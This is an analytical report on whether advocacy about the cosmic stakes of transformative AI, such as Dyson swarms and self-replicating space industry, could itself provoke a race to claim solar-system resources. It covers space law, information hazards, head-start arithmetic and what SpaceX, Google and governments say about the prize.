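# Whether Publicizing the Cosmic Stakes of Transformative AI Could Provoke a Race to Claim Space

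## The prize, the proposals to restrain a grab, and the worry about publicity

Space governance consists of the treaties, national laws and customs that determine what states and companies may do beyond Earth. Most work on it concerns satellites, debris and weapons in orbit. A few researchers study a more speculative problem. They think that advanced AI could make it possible, perhaps within decades, to build self-replicating industry in space, and that whoever starts first might permanently hold most of the solar system's energy and materials. They want governments to agree on rules before anyone can try. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working directly on space governance at 400 to 500, and the number researching it with the very long term in view at fewer than five.

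To win such rules, these researchers have to persuade people who have never thought about the matter. The size of the prize is what persuades them, but it also gives them a reason to start early. A minister who hears that the first mover may keep the solar system could call for a treaty or fund a head start. So an advocate has to decide whether to make the case at all and, if so, how to word it and whom to tell.

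### What the advocates expect

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and technology at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most writers on space and AI expect it to arrive through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does AI research and progress becomes very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, reports that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running them about tenfold. Together, these trends let the world run about 25 times as many AI "researchers" of a given skill as the year before. Human research effort grows by roughly 4% a year. If the trends last until AI research effort rivals human research effort, total effort will then grow hundreds of times faster than it does now, and the paper concludes that a century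 of technological progress could fit into a decade.

Human institutions and fields that need slow or costly experiments would speed up less. If the twentieth century had run at ten times its actual speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper's case for starting on the legal framework for offworld property now is that diplomats may not have time later.

Turning fast research into a prize in space would require self-replicating industry, meaning machines that mine, refine and build more machines like themselves with little human labour. Nobody has built such an industry. The key figure is its doubling time, the time it takes to double in size. Ten doublings multiply its size about a thousandfold and thirty about a billionfold, so a 1,000-tonne plant that doubled every year would grow to about a trillion tonnes in thirty years, if it never ran short of anything.

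An economy driven by transformative AI would run short of material and energy on Earth fairly quickly. Space has far more material and, above all, more sunlight. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could capture some of that light. The physicist Freeman Dyson discussed the idea in 1960. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³, so a swarm that caught one billionth of the Sun's light would supply about twenty thousand times what humanity uses now.

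The advocates fear a first-mover advantage, the extra share or power that an actor gains by starting before its rivals. They also fear lock-in, a state in which nobody can undo an early lead or decision. Researchers disagree about how large and durable a lead in space would be. An 80,000 Hours profile describes a scenario beyond the solar system that it calls very speculative. Self-replicating probes, all launched in one short burst, could settle most of the places anyone will ever settle, and the values and institutions that went with them might then persist for an extraordinarily long time.

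### What the law permits

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, bars states from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The treaty also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. On a quick reading, this seems to rule out what the advocates fear.

Later national laws point the other way. In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which entitles American citizens and companies to own, use and sell the resources they extract in space. Congress added that the country was not thereby claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have their own space mining laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploration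 which affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation under Article II. More than forty countries have now joined. China and Russia have not, and, as 80,000 Hours notes, they are building a rival lunar programme with a separate framework. The main space powers never joined the 1979 Moon Agreement, which was meant to set stricter rules on resources.

Defenders of the American reading often compare space with the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a trawler owns its catch. This reading leaves a gap, because an asteroid, unlike a fish stock, does not replenish itself. A company could take apart a whole asteroid and own every tonne of it without ever claiming the asteroid itself. Neither the treaty nor the Accords limit how much can be taken. The Accords also provide for safety zones around working sites, but it is unclear how large a zone can grow, or how long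 it can last, before it amounts to occupation. The rules on sunlight are even less clear. Spacecraft have collected it for decades without objection, and no rule caps how much one operator may intercept, even though collectors close to the Sun would shade any that a rival placed further out.

A space grab means taking or fencing off resources, sites or access before rules for sharing them are in place. Much of it could be done through steps that are each arguably lawful, which is why the advocates want a restraint agreement, meaning a treaty, pledge or norm under which actors hold back. This also makes publicity riskier, because a state or firm that took the message as a cue to hurry would break no clear rule.

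### True statements that do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced terms for this worry in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by the form the information takes. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, can be hazardous, and so can an idea without any details. An attention hazard arises when the facts are already available but drawing attention to them creates a risk. For example, an adversary may have countless ways to attack and not know which to pursue, and defenders who talk mostly about viruses help him narrow his search.

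Three different messages tend to travel together in talk about the cosmic stakes of AI, and they carry different risks.

One claim is that the prize in space is huge. Anyone can work this out from the Sun's output, and science fiction has used the idea for generations. If publicizing it is dangerous, that is only because it draws attention to an idea that is already available (an "attention hazard").

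Another claim is that the prize may come soon, though forecasters disagree widely about this. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects an AI civilisation to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two into its growth. The same article calls for more careful thought about what building a Dyson sphere would take. A false forecast would not be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, since his term covers true information, but it could start a rush just as easily. The claim could also make agreement between states harder. 80,000 Hours suggests that states may find it easier to agree about the very distant future because they care less about gains that far off (it adds that practice may not bear this out), and convincing a government that the matter is urgent would reduce that indifference.

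The third message is that the first to start may keep the prize. The incentive to race comes from exclusion, since nobody needs to hurry for a vast prize that everyone could share at leisure. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes this incentive without any reference to publicity. In a free-for-all, it argues, people could have reason to claim as much as possible as fast as possible, even if that meant burning up resources to speed up their probes. The article leaves open how much they would waste. Advocates can't easily leave this message out, because it is also the main reason to want rules early. Without it, a government could sensibly answer that the matter can wait until somebody is actually mining.

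### Where the worry appears in print

Very little writing addresses whether publicity about the prize could itself cause a grab. The closest discussions are two short comment exchanges on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money.

The older one is in the comments on Savoie's *Cause X guide* (2019), a survey of causes that the movement might be neglecting. Ben Harack described a project there on technologies for steering asteroids, which he had presented that year with Kyle Laskowski and Alana Watson. Their summary, Vision of Earth's *Asteroid Manipulation Poster* (2019), lists the incentives for bringing asteroids closer to Earth and then proposes remedies, a structure that troubles advocates today. The incentives include metals in quantities far larger than humanity's present reserves, and military bases that could yield "a decisive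 strategic advantage" and so make an arms race in space more likely. The remedies include compulsory sharing of trajectory data, a ban on steering any asteroid wider than 20 metres onto a path that crosses Earth's, and independent enforcement that no state could veto.

A reader asked whether publicising the danger might do more harm than good. He had never heard of it and guessed that most policymakers hadn't either. He also raised the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could each release an idea and the one who most underestimates its harm releases it. He recalled an argument that public talk of an AI arms race could make such a race more likely. After reading parts of the poster, though, he thought it more likely that the relevant officials already knew of the idea or soon would. The higher this baseline awareness, meaning what the relevant actors know or would soon learn without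 the advocates, the less harm an advocate can add.

Harack replied that the team had considered staying silent, had consulted others and had chosen every point on the poster with care. He said that some of the material was new and that Carl Sagan and the RAND Corporation had already covered the rest. On "arms race" language, he pointed to work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the rhetoric of an AI race, and said that someone still needed to make a systematic case for the kinds of speech that build the will for restraint. His main argument was that publicity would be more dangerous later, once there were established space forces and space industries to fight regulation. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that early publicity reaches regulators before it reaches the people who would found those forces and industries. Harack gave no evidence for that assumption, and the reader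 did not press him on it.

In late 2025 Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, argued that a single actor could seize humanity's long-term future by building a Dyson swarm, and that construction would take between 20 and 60 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who posts as kokotajlod, asked where the range came from. Stone answered that he had rebuilt a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg and varied it, for instance by mining asteroids instead of Mercury and by moving the swarm closer to the Sun. He did not want to share the result, partly because it was unfinished and partly because he was unsure how to handle the possible hazard of arguing that swarms are easier to build than people had thought.

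Kokotajlo did not think the model was hazardous. He argued that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and would already be racing to grow as fast as possible for fear of falling behind. They would not need to hear about Dyson swarms to start. Stone disputed the premise, saying that a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by switching its effort to space, either by investing very heavily or by starting first.

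Whether publicity is hazardous depends on this disagreement. If Kokotajlo is right, the race is under way regardless and publicity adds little to it. But if there is a shortcut that a trailing power might overlook, as Stone argues, then pointing it out is an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom described.

The exchange also shows that Stone's silence could protect little, because Kokotajlo made his own estimate publicly in the same reply. Mercury has a mass of roughly 10²³ kilograms, so a starting colony of 10⁹ kilograms would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴. That is about 46 doublings, which would take about four years at one doubling a month. He set aside limits such as getting rid of waste heat, so the figure is only an illustration, but it is far more alarming than the range Stone had published. Stone withheld the engineering detail, but the claims that a grab might come soon and that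 the first to start might win were already public.

Both exchanges consist of a few paragraphs of judgement between people who share most of their premises, and none of them is a minister, a general or the head of a launch company. Nobody has measured, by survey or experiment, whether officials who learn of the prize come to favour rules or seek a head start, so an advocate has to reason from related evidence.

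The first question is whether the claim is true, which depends on how much a head start in space would be worth and for how long. The next is whether governments and companies already believe in the prize. If they do, an advocate reveals little by describing it. If not, the question is how the news could lead actors who were holding back to start racing. Past cases can help test this, since diplomats and companies once advertised the riches of the seabed and the Moon, and scientists have warned the public and their governments about nuclear weapons and AI. An advocate then needs to weigh the possible harm against how much publicity could help secure an early agreement before deciding what to say, to whom and when.

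## How much a head start in space would be worth

The best-known numbers behind the idea of a lasting lead in space come from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The paper is about the Fermi paradox rather than rivalry. The paradox is that so old and large a universe shows no sign of other civilisations. The paper aims to show that a civilisation only somewhat more advanced than ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The launches would take a great deal of energy, and the paper sketches how humanity might get it by turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm.

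### Taking Mercury apart

The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They supply the power to mine material and launch it into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the sunlight falling on a collector would end up as useful power on Mercury, that a tenth of this power would go into lifting material, that half the planet would be suitable for making collectors, and that each batch of material would take five years to turn into collectors and move into the right orbit. On these assumptions, the project takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is dismantled in the last four years.

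The five-year build cycle is a delay, not the doubling time, though Stone confused the two when he discussed the model online. The paper gives no doubling time, but its inputs imply one. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts, of which about 300 go into lifting material. That lifts roughly a tonne a year, half of it usable, and a square metre of collector weighs about 4 kilograms. Each square metre therefore supplies enough material every year for about 135 more, which are ready five years later. If r is the long-run growth rate per year, then r = 135e^(−5r), and the doubling time is about eight and a half months.

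The 31 years begin only once fully automated mining and manufacturing exist, so the figure is not a forecast of when anyone could do this. Armstrong and Sandberg treat self-replicating machines and AI as plausible "over the next few millennia". They also imagine humanity working together, so their model includes no rival who starts later and falls behind.

In any case, the disassembly in the last four years looks too fast because of the heat it would produce. Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Spread over four years and the planet's surface, that is about 190 million watts per square metre. If 1% of it turned into heat on the ground, the surface would have to reach about 2,400 kelvin to radiate it away, well above iron's melting point of about 1,800. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the core but don't model it. This rough check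 doesn't rule out a swarm, since the small, cold asteroids that Stone would mine instead would shed heat far more easily. But it is a reason for advocates not to quote the 31 years as an engineering result.

### Stone's argument about rivals

Stone uses the model to make an argument about power, describing three stages at which a single actor could take control of humanity's long-term future. In the first, the actor dominates Earth through the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might dominate the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen either, the contest moves to the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, leaving next to nothing for the third, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop everyone else from setting out for other stars.

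His dates are loose. In the same piece, written in late 2025, he puts the start of swarm construction between 2035 and 2060 and the start of the second stage within 5 to 20 years.

Stone expects a first mover to do well in the second stage mainly because catching up gets expensive. By his figures, an actor's collector area grows to about 80 times its starting size after four years of building, and about 150 times after five. If the first mover spent $500 million to get started, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it. A large state could afford that, but Stone adds that making and launching so much hardware might take too long.

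The two multiples don't fit a constant doubling time. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months, and at that pace the area would reach about 240 times its initial size after five years, rather than 150. Growth in the fifth year alone corresponds to a doubling time of about 13 months, so extrapolating from the 80-fold figure would exaggerate the lead. The build delay may explain the mismatch. Early on, the original collectors still supply nearly all the power, so new ones arrive at a steady rate and the total grows linearly. Growth speeds up only when collectors built with the new ones' power start to arrive. Stone has withheld the model, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

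Stone's claim about energy has a bigger problem. He writes that 0.1% of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, which is far off whether he means the energy people use or the sunlight the planet receives. People used an average of 2,300 watts each in 2015, according to Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021). That made about 1.7 × 10¹³ watts in all, and the total is now close to 2 × 10¹³. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is about 19 billion times human use and about 2 million times the sunlight reaching Earth.

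The figure does roughly match the output of a complete swarm at Armstrong and Sandberg's one-third efficiency, which would be about 750 million times the sunlight reaching Earth, so Stone may have forgotten to divide by a thousand. His argument still holds after the correction, since even 2 million times Earth's sunlight would far exceed everything humanity now has. But an official who found the error would have reason to doubt the rest of the briefing.

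Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* makes the same basic claim more carefully. It says the first actor to get such industry running in space might win a lasting "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the whole world, and might do so peacefully and perhaps even lawfully. Forethought proposes an institute for space governance, but is much less confident that this work is important than it is about the article's other proposals, because space might start to matter only late in an intelligence explosion.

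### Lag and doubling time

In a simple example devised for this report, the size of a lead depends on the length of the head start relative to the doubling time. Suppose two actors start with equally large industrial plants in space, one starts a time L before the other, and both plants double in size every d. Once both are running, the leader's plant is always 2^(L/d) times as large as the follower's. If both keep growing until everything is claimed, and both keep what they have claimed, the leader ends up with a share of 2^(L/d) / (1 + 2^(L/d)).

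| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to follower, one-year lag | Leader's final share, one-year lag | Leader's final share, three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% | 51% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% | 54% |
| 8.5 months | 2.7 times | 73% | 56% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | over 99.9% | 89% |

Depending on the doubling time, a one-year lag could matter very little or be almost decisive, and estimates of the doubling time cover most of this range. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects physical capital to double in about a year once AI can do essentially all human work, though he has since said that faster growth is more plausible than he first thought. Kokotajlo used the one-month figure in his illustration. There are no measurements that would show which figure is more accurate.

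The formula leaves out most of what real rivals would do. It assumes that they have equal technology and equal starting plants, and that nobody copies, trades, sabotages or fights. It also assumes that claims are permanent, although no existing law guarantees that. Finally, it allows only one follower. With a one-year doubling time and four followers, each starting a year after the leader, the leader would finish with a third of the total.

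A follower can also make up for a late start by beginning with a larger plant than the leader did. A plant twice as large makes up for a lag of one doubling time, and one 80 times as large makes up for a little over six. If industry doubles once a year, a rich latecomer can cancel a one-year lag by spending twice as much. If it doubles every month, the latecomer would have to spend about 4,000 times as much, so outspending the leader is no longer a practical way to catch up.

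### Whether Earth settles the contest first

Davidson doubts that space would decide the winner. In reply to Stone, he guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that one country could pull decisively ahead without leaving the planet. If so, he wrote, it is unclear how much the second stage, expansion into space, adds.

Davidson gives his reasoning in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the gap between them widens but their relative size never changes. Davidson thinks AI could break this pattern. Once machines can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour and labour into more output, so its growth rate could rise as it gets bigger. He models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. In this model, the larger economy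 grows faster, so its share keeps rising.

The effect becomes extreme after very little growth. Suppose a leader starts with 60% of world output and a rival bloc, which neither trades with the leader nor copies it, has the other 40%. Under Davidson's equation, by the time the leader has grown 85-fold, the rival has grown only about threefold, and the leader holds about 98% of the total. If energy use rose in step with output, an 85-fold increase would bring it to about 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. So one side could win within six or seven doublings of its output, before it had much need of space.

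Davidson then raises objections to his own argument, including one about trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the rest traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and he thinks a country that led in AI might reach it alone.

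He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether any country would do that.

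Stone answered that growth on Earth must eventually slow or stop while a swarm keeps expanding, and that space might offer other advantages. Waste heat would limit growth on Earth. Humanity could double its energy use about 13 times before it matched all the sunlight Earth receives, and the planet would become dangerously hot well before that. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's full output would take about 44 doublings.

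Davidson also argues that space could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that pulled far ahead on Earth would eventually run out of things to invent, and others would catch up. But if it had 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, it would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology. This would require its claims to last, but it wouldn't require a race in space. Space could also enlarge a lead if a country with, say, 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources. Davidson finds that plausible but unproven, since rivals who saw it coming would have strong reasons to resist.

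If Davidson is right, a surprise start is less of a danger than one side dividing up space while it happens to be strong. A treaty about who may begin mining would not prevent such a division, so advocates would need rules that do.

### Whether rivals would start together

Kokotajlo agrees with Stone that a one-year head start would be decisive, but he doesn't expect one. His objection is that everyone with the necessary technology would already be racing.

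This helps only if the gap is short compared with the doubling time. With a one-month doubling time, a leader who starts a week early ends up with about 54% in the example above, but one who starts three months early gets 89%. Governments often take longer than three months to approve a large project, let alone carry it out. Kokotajlo's argument also applies only to those who already have the technology, and during an intelligence explosion others could take months longer to get it.

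Stone thought a trailing country that switched to space could still get a long head start, because its rivals might be too busy competing at home to follow or might not notice for some time. But he put only about a 20% chance on anyone hiding the early stages, and even then not for long.

A critic in the same discussion thought even that was far-fetched. Most of the necessary machinery doesn't exist, and the people working on parts of it are scattered and short of money. Developing it quickly would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which nobody could keep secret. Rivals who saw it could start their own, which would shrink the lead. The critic also doubted that a lead would be permanent, because sending power and data between planets is difficult and radiation damages equipment. Stone concedes that the owner of a swarm could lose to a rival on Earth with far more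 intelligent AI.

### The American lead in launch

SpaceX already carries nearly 80% of all payload sent into space, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). In the November 2026 Forethought podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)*, Davidson and Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its very large Starship rocket is flying. Aviation Week's *The Space Launch Bottleneck* reports that SpaceX has now caught a returning Starship upper stage, a step towards reusing the whole vehicle.

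Launch capacity limits how large a plant each side can start with. If each side's first plant were in proportion to its launch capacity, a 99-to-1 advantage would put the stronger side between six and seven doublings ahead. With a one-year doubling time, the weaker side would have to start more than six years early to make up for it. With a one-month doubling time, a seven-month head start would be enough. Fast replication therefore makes today's American lead less secure and Stone's trailing country more dangerous. This calculation assumes that the stronger side does not block the weaker side's launches.

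In the episode, Parrack and Davidson ask whether the United States could instead "pull up the ladder" and use its lead to shut others out of space. They discuss how rivals could fight back with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites, and whether dominance in space could undermine nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to shut others out but refrain from using them.

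The two also discuss whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. They mention that going first could bring scarce orbital slots, practice with robots in space, more chances to try things and improve them, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Most of these advantages of experience and position would help a first mover even if its industry could not yet copy itself. The episode also covers why this could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens.

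Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) published the most careful estimate so far, in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, less than two weeks before the podcast. They estimate that peaceful ways of keeping others out, such as occupying scarce orbits and the best sites on the Moon, would make a rival's entry into space only about 5–7% more expensive, which they call small given the stakes. Force could do more, but it would invite countermeasures in space and possibly war on Earth, and the leader would have to keep rivals out for long enough to outgrow them.

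They give about a 10% chance that space reflects the balance of power on Earth, about 85% that a first mover gains a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still overcome, and about 5% that it gains a decisive strategic advantage by shutting others out. These are the judgements of three people, who note that there may be other routes to such an advantage that they did not study. But one of the three is Stone, whose earlier piece described one or two companies coming to dominate the Sun's energy while nobody else could catch up. An advocate who cites only that piece would give a more alarming picture than Stone now does.

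### What an advocate can truthfully say

A short head start could bring a very large share of the solar system's resources if machines can one day build more of themselves in space, and if they double quickly compared with the time rivals take to respond. An advocate making this claim should include those conditions and add that nobody knows the doubling time, and that the result also depends on rivals being unable to copy the leader, outspend it or contest its claims. If an official wants a number, the advocate can give the middle case in the table, where a one-year lag and a one-year doubling time leave the leader with two thirds of the resources. Anyone can redo that sum, and the result is easier to defend than an 80-fold lead or a 700-million-fold increase in energy.

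Researchers who have studied the value of a head start in space, and who worry about it more than almost anyone, think that a lead others could overcome is about 17 times as likely as a decisive one won by shutting others out. An advocate therefore cannot honestly say that whoever gets there first will own the solar system. Early rules can still be worth having, because a 5% chance of one actor dominating everyone else is high for an irreversible outcome, and even a lead that rivals can overcome might do them great harm or tempt them to attack before it grows. But such a lead gives the advocate's audience less reason to hurry than a permanent prize would.

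## What governments and companies already believe about the prize

Publicity wouldn't alert SpaceX to the cosmic stakes, because the company, which is better placed than anyone else to start claiming space early, already knows about them. On 30 January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would run AI on solar power. SpaceX called them the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The term comes from a 1964 paper by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they use. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) explains in a footnote that a Type II civilisation can use all the energy its star puts out.

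The idea of capturing the Sun's whole output has already appeared in an American license application, which the FCC approved on 25 November 2026. That doesn't mean every important decision-maker knows what the advocates know. Someone can believe that the prize is huge without expecting it soon, or that going first brings an advantage without knowing how large the prize could get.

### How large a prize they see

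SpaceX has told investors much the same as it told the regulator. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June ahead of a planned public sale of shares, called space "the largest economic frontier in human history" and predicted a "perpetually expanding" civilisation that would eventually reach Type II. SpaceX estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, but $26.5 trillion of that is in AI and only $370 billion is in its space business. It lists asteroid mining and manufacturing on the Moon and Mars as future markets, but concedes that these industries do not exist today.

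Google has publicized the size of the prize too. In November 2025 it announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its AI chips on solar-powered satellites, and noted in the announcement that the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity generates as electricity.

American officials and the think tanks around them usually have a much smaller prize in mind. In December 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that works on technology and national security, held a two-day summit on AI and space for Space Force commanders, company founders and scientists. In *AI+ Space*, a summary of the summit, the group's chief executive, Bajraktari (2025), expected space products and services to become a trillion-dollar market by 2030, which would be only about 1% of the world economy. Bajraktari also mentioned orbital data centres, manufacturing in orbit and solar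 power beamed to Earth, but as new industries of ordinary economic size for the United States to lead.

### How soon they expect it

In its June filing, SpaceX expected to start launching AI satellites as early as 2028. By October the date was earlier, and computing in orbit may now arrive by 2027, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in a June 2026 video that the company already had most of the technology, and *Elon musk details SpaceX's plan for AI Data Centers in space* (The News International, 2026) gives the end of 2027 as the date for a dedicated satellite factory.

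SpaceX next wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing power in orbit every year, which it estimates would take thousands of launches and about a million tonnes of cargo annually. That is about 135 times the roughly 7,400 tonnes it launched in total from its founding to March 2026. It is counting on Starship, which it expected to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the rocket made a test flight as recently as 14 November.

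SpaceX has also warned investors that all of this may fail. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) that an earlier version of the filing already contained such warnings. In the June version, the company wrote that the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year, a lunar economy and industry between the planets "may be difficult or impossible to determine". The promises and warnings are weak evidence of what SpaceX's managers privately expect, because the promises help to sell shares and securities law requires the warnings. Reuters notes that the warnings also shield the company from liability.

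The company's spending is better evidence. In the first quarter of 2026, it made capital investments of $7.7 billion in AI and $1.1 billion in its space business. All of its AI computing was still on Earth. It also spent $930 million on Starship research and development. This spending suggests that the company takes orbital computing seriously but is still investing mainly in data centres on the ground.

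Google has been more tentative. It presented Suncatcher as a long-shot research project and planned to launch two prototype satellites with Planet Labs by early 2027. Its researchers thought the idea might be profitable if the price of reaching orbit fell to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. When they wrote, flying on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket cost 15 to 20 times as much.

Governments' current space deadlines are for projects on the Moon. NASA wants a nuclear reactor there by 2030, and China and Russia are aiming for one between 2033 and 2035. These are ordinary engineering schedules that make no allowance for an intelligence explosion.

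### Whether they think the first to arrive keeps it

Governments are most explicit about the advantage of arriving first when they discuss the Moon. On 31 July 2025 Sean Duffy, the American transportation secretary and then also acting head of NASA, ordered the agency to speed up work on its lunar reactor, in a directive published in full by NASA Watch (2025), an independent website. Duffy noted that China and Russia had announced a joint lunar reactor at least three times since March 2024. He warned that the first country to build a reactor there could declare a "keep-out zone" and so "significantly inhibit" the planned American presence. He wanted a reactor of at least 100 kilowatts ready for launch in the last three months of 2029.

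A lunar reactor could keep others out because the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to show "due regard" for one another's activities. Scientific American explained that this means not interfering with sensitive equipment that others have built. Duffy described one part of the Moon as the best because it had ice and sunlight, and added, "We want to get there first and claim that for America," according to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA, DOE solidify collaboration on a lunar surface reactor*. Article II of the treaty forbids such claims.

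The plan has outlasted Duffy's time at NASA. Space Daily (2026) reported that on 13 January 2026 the agency and the Department of Energy announced a memorandum committing them to a lunar reactor by 2030. Two specialists, Lal and Myers, had estimated that such a reactor would cost about $3 billion to develop over five years, according to OPB's *NASA plans to put a nuclear reactor on the moon* (2025). According to Duffy, NASA had spent a little over $200 million on this kind of reactor since 2000 without getting much closer to one that could fly.

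Experts may have helped prompt the directive by publishing. A report on space nuclear power came out before it, and The Space Review quoted a remark that it was almost as if NASA had read the report and decided to implement it. The magazine found the report's actual role unclear. If the report did have an influence, it shaped a programme the government already wanted, since Duffy justified the programme by citing China and Russia's announcements.

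The best-known Chinese statement comes from Ye Peijian, then head of the country's lunar exploration programme. Asked at Beijing's annual political sessions, probably in 2017, why China was going to the Moon, he compared it to the Diaoyu Islands, which China disputes with Japan, and compared Mars to Huangyan Island, a reef that the Philippines also claims. He said that descendants would blame the present generation for not going when it could, and that "If others go there, then they will take over". The Daily Beast, in *China's Looming Land Grab in Outer Space*, took this as a plan to occupy the Moon in the way China has occupied parts of the South China Sea. That reads a lot into one answer from an engineer defending his programme. His argument was nearly the same as Duffy's, that somebody will take the good places, so it should be their own country.

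Most of the more recent evidence on China comes through its rivals. Bajraktari writes that Beijing wants its lunar research station and crewed landings to give it the influence to shape international space standards by 2035. In July 2026 The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde revealed documents from a secret meeting of Chinese and Russian defence researchers in November 2023. According to The Space Review's *Two futures on the Moon*, one Chinese presentation called SpaceX's Starlink satellites a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons that could destroy them faster than SpaceX could replace them. If the account is accurate, some Chinese researchers already think an American company is shutting others out of low orbit.

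Companies make similar claims about themselves and each other. SpaceX tells investors that landing a rocket booster in 2015 gave it a lead of at least ten years. Its competitor Viasat has complained to the FCC that expanding Starlink further would help SpaceX "foreclose other operators" from scarce orbits and radio frequencies, according to *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites*.

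### Growth across the solar system

Almost everyone in these examples is competing over something that exists today: a few good sites on the Moon, useful orbits, radio frequencies, or influence over standards, whereas the advocates worry about industry that copies itself. The philosopher Will MacAskill made this contrast in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (August 2025). He thought that proposals for governing rapid expansion into space could prove popular and effective if the relevant parties discussed them seriously, but that they don't. He supposed this was because they see such expansion as "vanishingly unlikely within 10–30 years". He cites no interviews or surveys of them, so this explanation is a guess.

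Comparing power shows the difference in scale most clearly. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) puts SpaceX's first AI satellite at 150 kilowatts. A million such satellites would together have less than 1% of the power humanity uses now.

| | Power in watts | Compared with humanity's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's planned lunar reactor | 10⁵ | one 200-millionth |
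| One million satellites of SpaceX's first design | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | less than 1% |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 times |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion times |

SpaceX does have larger ambitions, and believes that a presence on the Moon could let it add about a terawatt (10¹² watts) of AI computing a year. At that pace, it would need 380 trillion years to match the Sun's output. Only industry that uses its output to build more industry could reach Type II soon enough to matter to a planner, and SpaceX's published targets are amounts to be added each year. Musk has come closest to the advocates' idea with his plan for "a self-growing city on the Moon", a phrase that Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* mocked by quoting it beside the warnings in the filing. A city that grows by making its own parts would be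 a step towards self-replicating industry. Musk is evidently familiar with the ideas behind the argument, whether or not he has worked out how a short doubling time would affect a head start.

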